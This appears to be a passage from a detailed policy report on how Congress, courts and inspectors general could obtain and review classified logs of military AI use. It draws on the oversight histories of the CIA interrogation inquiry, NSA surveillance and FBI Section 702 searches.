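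The Grok session is a closer fit because the president was the user. In *Trump v. Thompson* (2021), the D.C. Circuit went through the *Mazars* considerations for official White House records and found that the House had met them, but the sitting president, Joe Biden, supported releasing those records. In either kind of case, a committee would do better to request records about one target from one week than everything a model had produced.

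### The notice statutes

Four sets of rules require the executive branch to report on secret activities to Congress without being asked. Whether an AI log falls under them depends on what the user was doing.

| Subject | What the executive must report | Who receives it | Whether it reaches an AI log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities | Current activities, significant plans and significant failures | Both intelligence committees | Yes, if a committee asks and the log concerns intelligence |
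| Covert action | The president's written finding and later significant changes | Both intelligence committees, or at first only the Gang of Eight | Yes, if a committee asks; the finding need not mention AI |
| Sensitive military operations | Certain lethal and capture operations, within 48 hours | The defence committees | Not automatically; the notice covers the operation |
| Special access programmes | New programmes 30 days before they start, and a yearly report | The defence committees, or only their leaders if the programme is "waived" | Not automatically; the reports cover the programme |

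The first and broadest duty comes from the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, which requires agency heads to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of what their agencies do. Agency heads must also give either committee the material on intelligence activities that it requests. A committee could therefore ask for a particular log, and the agency would need a legal reason to refuse.

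The same provision supplies a possible reason, because the duty applies only so far as it is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An official could try to fit many logs under that phrase. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091*, a plain-language guide to a neighbouring section, summarises that section as a ban on refusing to tell the committees something on the grounds that it would be an unauthorised disclosure. The statute provides only that the Act itself gives no authority for such a refusal, so a president could still rely on the Constitution.

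Agencies must send the committees a written report on any "significant intelligence failure", as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3092* explains. The Chinese ship incident looks like such a failure, but the public doesn't know whether any agency sent a report. The law is less clear about targeting. When a model reads satellite images and intercepts, that is plainly intelligence work, but when it ranks targets and drafts the legal case for a strike, the Pentagon can call that part of a military operation. Both may appear within a few lines of each other in the same log.

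Even with complete compliance, the committees could not veto an intelligence activity. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2021) state that the law does not require their approval before one starts.

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the US government means to hide its role. The president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary and normally report it to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, who by custom usually attend briefings without staff. The finding must disclose certain outside participants but not government contractors, so it could omit a company like Palantir that supplied the AI. Traditional military activities, including most of the air war against Iran, are exempt from the whole procedure.

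The 48-hour rule covers lethal and capture operations outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict. It seems to apply to the Maduro raid, but a notice could accurately describe the whole raid without mentioning Claude.

Special access programmes limit who may know of them more tightly than their classification level requires. A 2012 Air Force instruction, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised, gave members of the defence committees access to all the Pentagon's special access programmes except waived ones. The law lets the secretary of defense limit briefings on waived programmes to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. A chatbot that thousands of analysts use at the Secret level is unlikely to be a special access programme itself, but when someone uses it inside one, the log contains that programme's secrets and takes on its restrictions.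 A committee could therefore be free to read most of an analyst's logs but have no access to those from work inside such a programme.

### Members and their staff

Members of Congress do not apply for security clearances. Under the Air Force instruction, they become eligible for classified information when they are elected. House members must swear an oath of secrecy before seeing any, while senators need not. Their main difficulty is time, because comparing a model's answers with the images it was given takes days. A staffer will almost always do that work.

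The chambers limit how many staffers can do this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a House member may have two cleared personal aides, and neither may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers much material from intelligence sources. Senators also get two, or three if they sit on certain committees. For committee staff, the chair decides which positions need clearances and makes the requests, so the minority depends partly on the chair's goodwill. Executive agencies then decide whether to grant the clearances, and *Egan* makes a refusal hard to challenge.

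A personal aide with a Secret clearance could in principle read a targeting log from a Level 6 network. The ship log would probably be off limits to every personal aide in the House because it contained intercepts. NPEC, a non-proliferation policy group, argued in a memo that Congress has constrained its own oversight with such limits and that each member should have at least one aide with access to this kind of material. The usual reason for limiting access is that more readers increase the risk of leaks. But formal access to AI logs could easily be worthless if too few of the people who have it can interpret them.

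For members outside the relevant committee, access depends on that committee's rules. The House Armed Services Committee promises access to any House member with the appropriate clearance and a need to know. The House Intelligence Committee is much more restrictive. After consulting the senior minority member, its chair can give an outside member full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing, and can decide whether the member may take notes. The committee may also restrict access at the executive branch's request.

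A member who writes alone has even less standing. The 2012 instruction required the Air Force to treat such a request for records like one from "any other requester", unless the member was acting for a committee, a chamber or a constituent. The Justice Department took a similar position for the whole executive branch in 2017. Although Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, this reading did not oblige Hegseth to answer the ten questions in her July letter.

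### Silos between the committees

In October 2017, militants in Niger ambushed a convoy and killed four American soldiers. Senators complained that they had not known what the troops were doing there. Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues argue in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (2021) that the main cause was fragmented reporting rather than executive secrecy. Different committees had received notices about different programmes in Niger, under different legal authorities, and nobody in Congress was in a position to put them together.

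Decisions to go to war, military operations and intelligence each belong to a different pair of congressional committees, a division Hathaway and colleagues call "siloing". Drones and cyber operations don't fit those divisions. Congress responded with new reporting rules for each kind of operation. The rules filled gaps but also entrenched the separation, because each new report went to particular committees. Jamil Jaffer, a former counsel to committees in both chambers, told the researchers that the intelligence committees "jealously protect" their access to sensitive material.

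The study relies largely on anonymous interviews with lawyers and staff in Congress and the executive branch. It aimed for more than one source for any significant claim, but the Niger explanation comes mostly from one former staffer, who had pieced it together from public reports. That explanation may therefore understate what the executive branch withheld. The general point is easier to accept because the committee rules are public and do restrict sharing.

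AI probably makes the problem worse. In the Minab strike, the old data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the targeting system, Maven, belonged to the military. The intelligence committees could have learned that the database was out of date, and the armed services committees that Maven was fast, without either having cause for alarm.

Hathaway and colleagues would have more members serve on several committees at once, require joint briefings, let members share secrets with each other under defined conditions, and create a congressional national security council to coordinate the work. They reject a single national security "super committee". Joint briefings look most useful for AI, because a targeting log mixes intelligence with operations and a reviewer needs both to follow it. They are also easy to arrange, though more people hear the classified material.

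### Where a request for targeting logs can stall

The senators who wrote about Minab asked for the military's inquiry but not the targeting log. Suppose that in February 2027 the new chair of House Armed Services asks for the log's record of every query and answer about the school in the month before the strike.

The Pentagon might first reply that the log contains SCI and belongs with the House Intelligence Committee, which has the stronger statutory right to demand it. But that committee's members may have other priorities, and if they get the log, their rules let them give Armed Services only a briefing. The two chairs could take weeks to settle which committee will request the log.

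If some of the planning took place in a waived programme, the Pentagon could show those pages only to the chair and the senior minority member. The two might then have to review thousands of lines of system output without the one staffer who knows how to read it, and they could not ask that staffer about it afterwards.

Next, the Pentagon would probably offer a substitute, such as a briefing or the finished inquiry. Many committee chairs would accept it, and sometimes they'd be right to, because a good investigator's report can explain more than raw data. But the committee couldn't check the substitute against the record, which is the problem that stopped the AT&T talks. The committee might settle for reading a sample of the records at the Pentagon, as Senate staff read CIA files at an agency site during their inquiry into interrogations.

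If the talks failed, the chair could issue a subpoena. Enforcing one against an official who has the president's support is slow. The House can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department does not prosecute officials who withhold records because the president has claimed privilege. The House can also sue. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021. A dispute over Justice Department records on Fast and Furious, a failed operation against gun trafficking, lasted from a subpoena in 2011 to a settlement in 2019. Subpoenas from the House that takes office in January 2027 will expire when its two-year term ends.

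A statute lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court, but it does not cover executive officials who refuse on official grounds. An inspector general has a separate legal right to records and might well get the log sooner.

Congress can get records faster by withholding money than by suing. The defence bill that became law in December 2025 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on boats. A similar clause could cover AI logs. A president could veto a defence bill over that clause, but would be much less likely to do so than to veto the clause as a separate bill.

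### If a member reveals what a log contains

A member who wants to tell the public about something alarming in a log has some protection under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put them in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that neither Gravel nor an aide who helped him could be prosecuted for this, but that the protection did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher.

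Under the Speech or Debate Clause, a House member could read a classified log of an AI model's mistakes on the House floor without risking prison, but would not be protected if they sent the same log to a reporter. The clause protects an aide only when the aide is helping with a legislative act, such as the speech. It does not protect an engineer or analyst who leaks the log to the member.

The House and Senate ethics committees can investigate a member who discloses intelligence without permission. Either chamber can censure one of its members or, by a two-thirds vote, expel them. The executive might also share less with the member's committee afterwards, so the other members could lose access because of one person's disclosure.

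As a formal alternative, each intelligence committee can vote to make classified information public. If the president objects, the full chamber can decide. The House committee used its version of this procedure in February 2018 to release a Republican memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump supported the release, so the vote did not test what happens when a president objects.

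## What happened when earlier secret records were reviewed

Congress and the courts reviewed secret records long before language models produced any. Four programmes since 2001 are documented well enough to compare: the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, the National Security Agency's (NSA) wiretapping without warrants, the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, and the FBI's searches of intercepted messages. Some people outside each programme knew something about it while most of the public knew little or nothing.

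The cases differ in five ways that would also matter for AI: whether the record was complete, whether the reviewer controlled a copy, how late the review came, whether the public saw the findings, and whether the reviewer could impose consequences.

### The Senate inquiry into CIA interrogations

In 2002 the CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and using coercive methods, including waterboarding, to question some of them. For four years, only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee received briefings on the programme. The other members heard about it in September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush announced it publicly.

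The inquiry grew out of a December 2007 New York Times report that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first interrogations. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee for most of the inquiry, told the Senate that the agency had done this over the objections of the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence (Feinstein, 2014, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*). In a second speech nine months later, she cited CIA emails showing that the agency destroyed the tapes shortly after its lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them (Feinstein, 2014, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study*).

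Michael Hayden, then CIA director, testified that the committee could have had the tapes if it had asked, but the committee had not known they existed. Hayden offered the CIA's written cables about the interrogations instead, calling them "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes.

Committee staff spent many months reading thousands of these cables and had a summary by early 2009. The cables described brutal, round-the-clock interrogations that bore little resemblance to what Hayden had told the committee. He had offered the cables as a substitute for the tapes, and they were good enough to contradict his account. But nobody could compare them with the tapes, and whatever the interrogators left out of the cables is lost.

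In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry, two months after President Obama ended the programme.

The committee wanted the files delivered to its own offices. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, instead proposed a secure building in northern Virginia, where the agency would set up a separate computer network for the committee's staff. The committee agreed, on the condition that no CIA personnel except IT staff could enter its part of the network. CIA contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times before releasing it. The pages arrived without an index, and the committee's staff had to ask the CIA for a search tool.

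In 2010 the staff noticed that documents had disappeared. CIA personnel had cut off access to about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. By Feinstein's account, the agency first denied this, then blamed its IT contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised that May. Feinstein argued that none of this could have happened if the files had been in the Senate.

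That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA summary, now known as the Panetta review, which acknowledged significant CIA wrongdoing. Most of the review later vanished from the committee's network too, but the staff had printed a portion. In June 2013 the CIA sent the committee an official response disputing findings that its own review had accepted. The staff then took the printout, with sensitive names removed, to a safe in a Senate office building, where the CIA could not withdraw it.

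In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's files to see whether the staff had the review. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that two lawyers and three IT employees had improperly accessed the files, and that the three IT employees had not been candid about it in interviews. After Director John Brennan ordered a halt, the agency's security office still ran its own investigation and read some of the Senate staff's emails. The CIA also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, but the inspector general found no factual basis for the accusation.

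Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, according to *CIA director reverses himself on Senate spying* (2014), but the Justice Department did not prosecute anyone. An unnamed Senate aide told PBS that one reason was that the computers were on a CIA network, which the agency had a right to monitor. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) recommended no discipline for the five employees, partly because nobody had set clear rules for the network. Both reasons arose from the decision to read the files on the agency's premises.

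The committee's record had other gaps. McClatchy reported in 2014 that the White House had held back more than 9,000 documents. The staff conducted no interviews, because CIA officers were under criminal investigation and the agency would not tell its employees to take part. They used transcripts and summaries of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. Republicans withdrew their staff in 2009, citing the same investigation, and their absence made it easier for critics to call the result partisan.

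The committee approved the study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. It published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after the CIA's response and then four months of argument over what to black out. The full 6,700-page report is still classified. Staff had checked 20 cases that the CIA cited as evidence that coercion had stopped plots or led to captures, and Feinstein told the Senate that "not a single case holds up". The CIA continued to dispute important parts of the study.

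The study did not lead to any prosecutions, and the criminal investigation had closed in 2012 without charges over the interrogations. But in 2015 Congress passed a law that limits every US agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. The committee couldn't have imposed that limit by itself, but its published findings probably helped to persuade the rest of Congress, though an executive order had already set the same limit in 2009. Because of the law, a president can no longer restore the old methods by signing a new order.

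### Warrantless surveillance and the Rockefeller letter

Unlike those who investigated the CIA, the overseers of the NSA's wiretapping had no documents to read, only what officials told them. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders. The administration briefed a few congressional leaders, much as presidents brief the Gang of Eight on covert action.

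Senator Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. UPI (2005) reported that, according to his staff, nobody briefed him on the surveillance until 17 July, when he met Vice President Dick Cheney. The programme was then 21 months old. Hayden, then head of the NSA, gave the briefing, and Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day.

Rockefeller's letter to Cheney, as Media Matters (2006) quotes it, is mostly about the limits on his oversight. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that security rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. Talking Points Memo reported that he could not discuss it with other members of his own committee either. The ACLU pointed out that even staff with the highest clearances could not be briefed. Rockefeller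 kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. The journalist James Risen, quoted by EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

The letter became public in December 2005, days after The New York Times revealed the surveillance. Bush had defended the programme partly by saying that congressional leaders had been told about it more than a dozen times. In a statement that the blog Progress Pond reproduced, Rockefeller answered that the administration had never given those members a chance to "either approve or disapprove" it. The White House could therefore cite the briefings in its defence, even though the members who received them could not properly judge what they had heard.

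The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had expressed such deep concern at the time. Roberts also argued that a senator has plenty of ways to pressure the executive branch.

In principle, Rockefeller could have pressed for a closed hearing, delayed nominations, or described the programme on the Senate floor without risking prosecution. But he would have had to act without a lawyer's view on whether the programme was illegal, and he could not have explained most of these steps to the colleagues whose votes he needed. It is hard to say how much of the failure was his and how much was due to the rules.

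People inside the executive branch did get the programme changed before it became public. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of it had no legal basis. James Comey, the acting attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, were ready to resign over it, and Bush altered the programme. Both men had the legal advice that Rockefeller lacked, and their resignations would have hurt Bush politically as he sought re-election.

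After the programme was exposed, the administration moved the surveillance under court orders in 2007. In 2008 Congress authorised similar collection and gave the phone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits. No official lost a job or faced charges for running the programme.

### Bulk telephone records and the 2009 court orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had powers that Rockefeller did not. It consists of federal judges who rule on surveillance requests, mostly in secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says in its yearly statistical report (ODNI, 2026) that the court can "terminate, modify, or limit" the government's authority when it is dissatisfied with how agencies follow the rules. In 2009 the court used this power on one of the NSA's largest programmes.

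From May 2006 the court had allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search them only with a number they reasonably suspected, based on specific facts, of being linked to terrorism.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule every day. The NSA used an automated system to compare new call records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard. It had described the list to the court inaccurately since 2006. The agency later said that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system.

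Judge Reggie Walton responded with an order on 2 March 2009. It allowed the NSA to keep collecting the records but required analysts to get the court's approval for each search, except where there was an imminent threat to someone's life. Walton wrote that the safeguards the court had relied on when it approved the programme had "never functioned effectively".

The case-by-case rule lasted about six months. The NSA examined its systems from end to end, reported further violations, and changed its procedures. In September 2009 the court let the agency approve its own searches again.

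This step was milder than ending the programme, which may have made the court more willing to take it. If Walton could only have approved or ended the collection, he would have had to weigh the privacy violations against the chance of missing an attack. Instead, he could keep the data available for emergencies and take routine decisions away from the NSA until it had fixed the problem. A similar order for AI might let a targeting model keep running but require someone outside the command to approve each target it proposed.

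But the judges did not discover the violations themselves. They renewed the programme for almost three years on the basis of a false description, and acted only after the government's own lawyers looked into it. A court that relies on an agency's account of a system is much less able to detect violations than one whose experts can examine the system.

The public played no part in the correction. The government released the 2009 orders in September 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme and while a lawsuit for the documents was pending. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, so disclosure seems to have helped end a programme that the secret orders had only corrected.

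### FBI searches of Section 702 data

Section 702, the 2008 law that followed the warrantless wiretapping, requires US communications companies to hand over the messages of selected foreigners abroad. The collection includes messages Americans send to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it by an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably narrow, and rest on specific facts suggesting that it will succeed.

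The FBI's systems record these searches, and lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division audit them. This case is the most similar of the four to reviewing an AI log, because the auditors can see what a particular user typed.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that audits found no significant problems in the first several years. From about 2016, the auditors found a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the standard. A "batch" tool made this worse by letting one user search for thousands of people under a single justification.

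The surveillance court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. One problem was that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not require users to record why a search about an American was justified, so its auditors could see the search but not the reason for it. The FBI began requiring a reason in 2019 and let users pick one from a drop-down menu. The court doubted that a menu choice was a statement of facts, and in late 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with a free-text box.

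The violations had continued in the meantime. In 2020 and 2021 the auditors reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A court opinion released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, according to The Washington Post. Staff also mislabelled more than 60,000 searches in 2021 alone, over 90% of them by marking an American as a foreigner.

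Many people who broke the rules did not know they were searching intercepted messages. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. In the summer of 2021, the FBI reversed that default on instructions from the Justice Department's leadership, and more changes followed.

| Year | Reported FBI searches about Americans | Main changes that year |
|---|---|---|
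| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more; free-text reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval by senior officials for searches about politicians and journalists; yearly training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; lawyer's approval for all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | By law, approval before every search about an American and an audit afterwards |
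| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable new rules |

The figure for 2021 comes from The Record and the later ones from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The figures count unique search terms. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50, so the totals also include some foreigners.

The first drop, of 96%, exaggerates what the reforms achieved. Intelligence officials said at the time that about 1.9 million of the 2021 search terms, before they removed duplicates, concerned possible victims of foreign hacking, which made it an unusual year. The new default would also have cut accidental searches immediately, without improving anyone's judgement.

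The change in the type of error is better evidence that staff learned the rules. In the year after the 2024 law, most of the remaining violations were administrative, such as typing mistakes, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches. However, the inspector general relied on the auditors' findings and did not re-examine individual searches. A 2026 staff report by the civil liberties board, PCLOB, also credits the approval rules with reducing violations.

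These results cover only searches that the systems logged. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool whose searches about Americans nobody counted or tracked. A March 2025 court opinion discusses this, and the Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement for such searches, drew attention to it. The total for 2024 is therefore probably too low, by an amount outsiders cannot calculate. An auditor who checks every log entry may still miss a whole category of use if a tool doesn't write to the log.

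The problem persisted a year later. When the court renewed its approval of the programme in March 2026, it objected to filtering tools at agencies with access to the raw data, according to The American Prospect, which cites reporting by The New York Times.

Some FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they worry that agents may now be avoiding searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. The inspector general did not investigate why the number of searches fell, so this is possible, but the evidence is anecdotal.

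The FBI can take away a user's access after repeated mistakes. The court can also refuse to approve a use before it begins. In February 2025, it rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the rules protecting Americans' privacy were too loose. It approved the plan in April, after the government tightened the rules, according to ODNI.

Congress can let the whole authority expire, and it did in June 2026, though not as a planned penalty for the FBI. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026) reported that attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties. The law allows collection to continue until the court's latest yearly approval runs out, which *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), citing the Brennan Center, says will happen on 17 March 2027. In mid-November Congress had not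 settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, or whether to require a warrant before agents search the collected data for Americans.

Some of the checks have since weakened. The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search about an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The FBI's internal audit office, which shares that work, has long had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau moved to fold it into another division. The Justice Department was also still withholding records of violations in April 2026, although a federal judge had ordered their release in March, according to Eddington's *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (2026).

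### The four cases compared

| | CIA interrogations | Warrantless wiretaps | Telephone records | FBI searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the record complete? | No. The CIA destroyed tapes, and the White House withheld files | No. Members heard briefings | No. The NSA misdescribed its system to the court | Partly. Early entries lacked reasons, and one tool kept no count |
| Did the reviewer control a copy? | Only of some printouts | No | The court held the NSA's filings, not its data | Not as far as is known. Auditors relied on the FBI's records |
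| How late was the review? | The full inquiry began after the programme ended | 21 months after the start, for Rockefeller | Nearly three years after the court's first approval | Within months of a search, though serious problems lasted about five years |
| Did the public see the findings? | A summary, in 2014 | The letter, after a leak in 2005 | Yes, in 2013, four years later | Yes, in part, often a year or more later |
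| Could the reviewer impose consequences? | Not alone. Congress later changed the law | Not alone | Yes. The court took over approval of searches | Yes. The court could refuse approval, and the FBI could remove a user's access |

The surveillance court oversaw both programmes that changed in response to a formal review while they were still running. It saw the records less directly than the Senate's staff saw the CIA's files, since much of what it knew came from Justice Department lawyers. But the government had to renew the court's approval every few months for telephone records and every year for Section 702, so an agency that ignored the judges' questions risked losing the programme at the next renewal. The CIA could refuse to answer Feinstein's questions in January 2014 without that risk.

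The quality of the record matters as well as the power to impose consequences. The court had power over the telephone programme from 2006 but didn't use it until 2009, when it received an accurate description of the programme. In both court cases, the Justice Department's lawyers found the violations and had a duty to report them. The court could act because those lawyers reported the violations, and an administration that discouraged them from doing so could weaken the court without changing its powers.

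The cases provide less evidence on whether a reviewer needs its own copy of the records. Only the CIA inquiry was visibly hampered by not having one, and the committee still finished its study. The value of a copy probably depends on how hostile the agency is. A cooperative agency won't withdraw documents, but a reviewer may not learn whether an agency is cooperative until documents start to disappear.

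The court made its 2009 corrections in secret, before the public findings came out, so those findings cannot explain them. Publicity seems to have mattered more for legislation. Congress changed the law on interrogation and ended the bulk collection of phone records only after the public knew about both.

No such court reviews classified AI use. The closest equivalent to a regular renewal is the yearly defence budget, but it covers so much else that legislators are reluctant to delay it over one programme.

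Four cases can't separate the five factors, especially since they tend to occur together. For example, the reviewer with the power to refuse renewal also got regular reports, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which had more effect. The sample also includes only cases that became public, mostly through leaks or scandals. If a committee persuaded an agency in a closed briefing to drop a bad programme, there may be no public record of it. There may also be undisclosed programmes whose overseers missed problems, or noticed them and kept quiet. The sample could therefore make secret oversight look either worse or better than it is.

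None of the four programmes used generative AI, and reviewing a model's output is harder than reviewing a search. An auditor can often decide whether an FBI search had a factual basis by reading the agent's explanation. To decide whether a model was right about a truck or a ship's cargo, the auditor also needs the images or intercepts behind the answer. The Justice Department also had far fewer searches to audit than there are prompts on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. There were 5,518 reported searches about Americans in the year it began auditing all of them.

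## Inspectors general, boards and ombudsmen at work

In September 2026, Warner, Reed and Coons asked inspectors general to investigate the Minab strike and the Chinese ship, and wanted them to have unrestricted access. The Pentagon's inspector general already has nearly unrestricted access, and can read the department's classified records without a subpoena, a committee vote or a negotiation over who checks the editing. But the secretary of defense can lawfully stop the office's inquiries into intelligence and war plans, and the president can dismiss the inspector general.

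Some other review bodies are protected from dismissal but have little access to intelligence, and a few abroad can block an operation before it starts.

### What the Pentagon's inspector can read

*DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013), a note from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Pentagon instruction that gives the inspector general's office "expeditious and unrestricted access" to records of any classification, on paper or in digital form. The office also has the right to copies, and no officer, employee or contractor may refuse its requests. The Defense Department reissued the instruction in November 2024.

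With a right to copies, an inspector would avoid the problem Senate staff had when documents disappeared from a CIA network. The rule covers contractors, so it should also apply to any readable logs that Palantir or a cloud host keeps for the department.

The Pentagon also has a senior intelligence oversight official, who works for the secretary. FAS's *DoD* (2017) quotes a directive that gives this official "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence activities, including special access programmes. The official may therefore read an AI log that is closed to most members of the defence committees. FAS adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well this internal system works.

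The main exception to the inspector's access is in the statute that governs the office. The U.S. Code places the inspector under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in any audit or investigation that requires information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may forbid the inspector to start, continue or finish such an inquiry, but only after deciding that national security requires it, according to LegalFix's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, which reproduces the provision under its older numbering.

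Both of the senators' cases fall within that list. The strike on the school involved an operational plan and target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the report on the ship drew on intercepts, so Hegseth could legally stop either inquiry.

Using the power to stop an inquiry would hurt a secretary politically. The inspector must report any use of it to Congress, as PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General* summarises, and the statute allows 30 days for this. The secretary then has another 30 days to give the committees reasons. A committee that had never heard of an AI system could learn from such a notice that there was something about it to hide. But the inspector has to report only when a secretary formally uses the power, so nobody has to tell Congress about an inquiry that an inspector never proposes because they expect a refusal.

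The attorney general has a similar power over the Justice Department's inspector general, according to Counsel Stack. The energy secretary can withhold certain nuclear and intelligence information from the Energy Department's inspector general but must explain the decision in writing within seven days, as PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* notes. Congress is also considering changing the powers of the intelligence community's inspector general.

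### The 2015 opinion and the 2016 law

An agency's lawyers can also narrow an inspector's access by interpreting the law. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors access to "all records" of their agencies, but other statutes restrict who may see wiretapped conversations, grand jury evidence and credit reports. In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, had to decide which rule applied when the department's own inspector asked for such material.

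According to an opinion published by the Department of Justice (2015), the Inspector General Act of 1978 did not override the specific limits on disclosure in secrecy laws. Officials could give the inspector general protected material in "many, but not all" reviews, depending on the exceptions in each law.

The same day, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General protested in *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015) that the opinion undermined its independence. The office could still receive much of the material with the department's agreement, but it objected to losing independent access. The council of federal inspectors general, CIGIE (2015), told Congress that the opinion let the department under review decide what its inspector general could see.

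Congress first responded with a clause in the 2016 spending law that barred the Department of Justice from denying its inspector general timely access to the records. The department's lawyers accepted in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) that it had to comply, but the clause lasted only until the end of that fiscal year. In December 2016 Congress passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which permanently gives inspectors general access despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions the inspector general and limits the office's access.

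An AI log could easily contain part of a wiretapped call that an agent had asked a model to summarise. In 2015 the Justice Department could have claimed the right to decide whether its inspector general saw that part. Since the 2016 law, it cannot rely on the wiretap statute to make that claim. The defense secretary can still block inquiries because the provision granting that power, unlike the wiretap statute, expressly mentions the inspector general.

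### The auditor that works for Congress

The comptroller general heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for up to 15 years, and only Congress, not the president, can end the term early. The GAO has staff with security clearances and regularly audits classified weapons programmes, so it might seem the natural reviewer for military AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is weakest at overseeing intelligence. Its head, the comptroller general, can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department went further and argued that Congress had left intelligence oversight to the intelligence committees, which would exclude the GAO. Congress pushed back in 2010 by requiring the director of national intelligence to write rules for the GAO's access.

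The resulting rules, Intelligence Community Directive 114 of 2011, direct agencies to cooperate with the GAO in general but to withhold, as a rule, information about "core" intelligence work, including collection operations and analytical techniques. GAO auditors could probably find out what the Pentagon paid for a model and how it tested the model. But if they asked how the model had analyzed the intercepts about the Chinese ship, the agency that collected them could call that an analytical technique and refuse to answer.

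### What inspectors have found about AI

The Defense Department inspector general's main public report on AI, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024), found that the office was late with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. As a result, other offices were unsure what it was responsible for, and the office and the department's chief information officer were confused about their roles. The inspector general, Robert Storch, recommended that the office finish both documents. The department supplied a newly approved plan and said it was revising its guidance.

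This was useful management advice, and the department acted on some of it. But Storch's warning was that the Pentagon might not get AI's full benefits. The published summary contains nothing about a model giving a wrong answer or a user relying on one.

On 10 February 2026, 18 days before the bombing of Iran began, the Pentagon's inspector general completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, was integrating Maven. The inspector general's office lists the report as classified, with no redacted version available. The report may be the best independent account of Maven before the war, or it may deal mostly with staffing and budgets.

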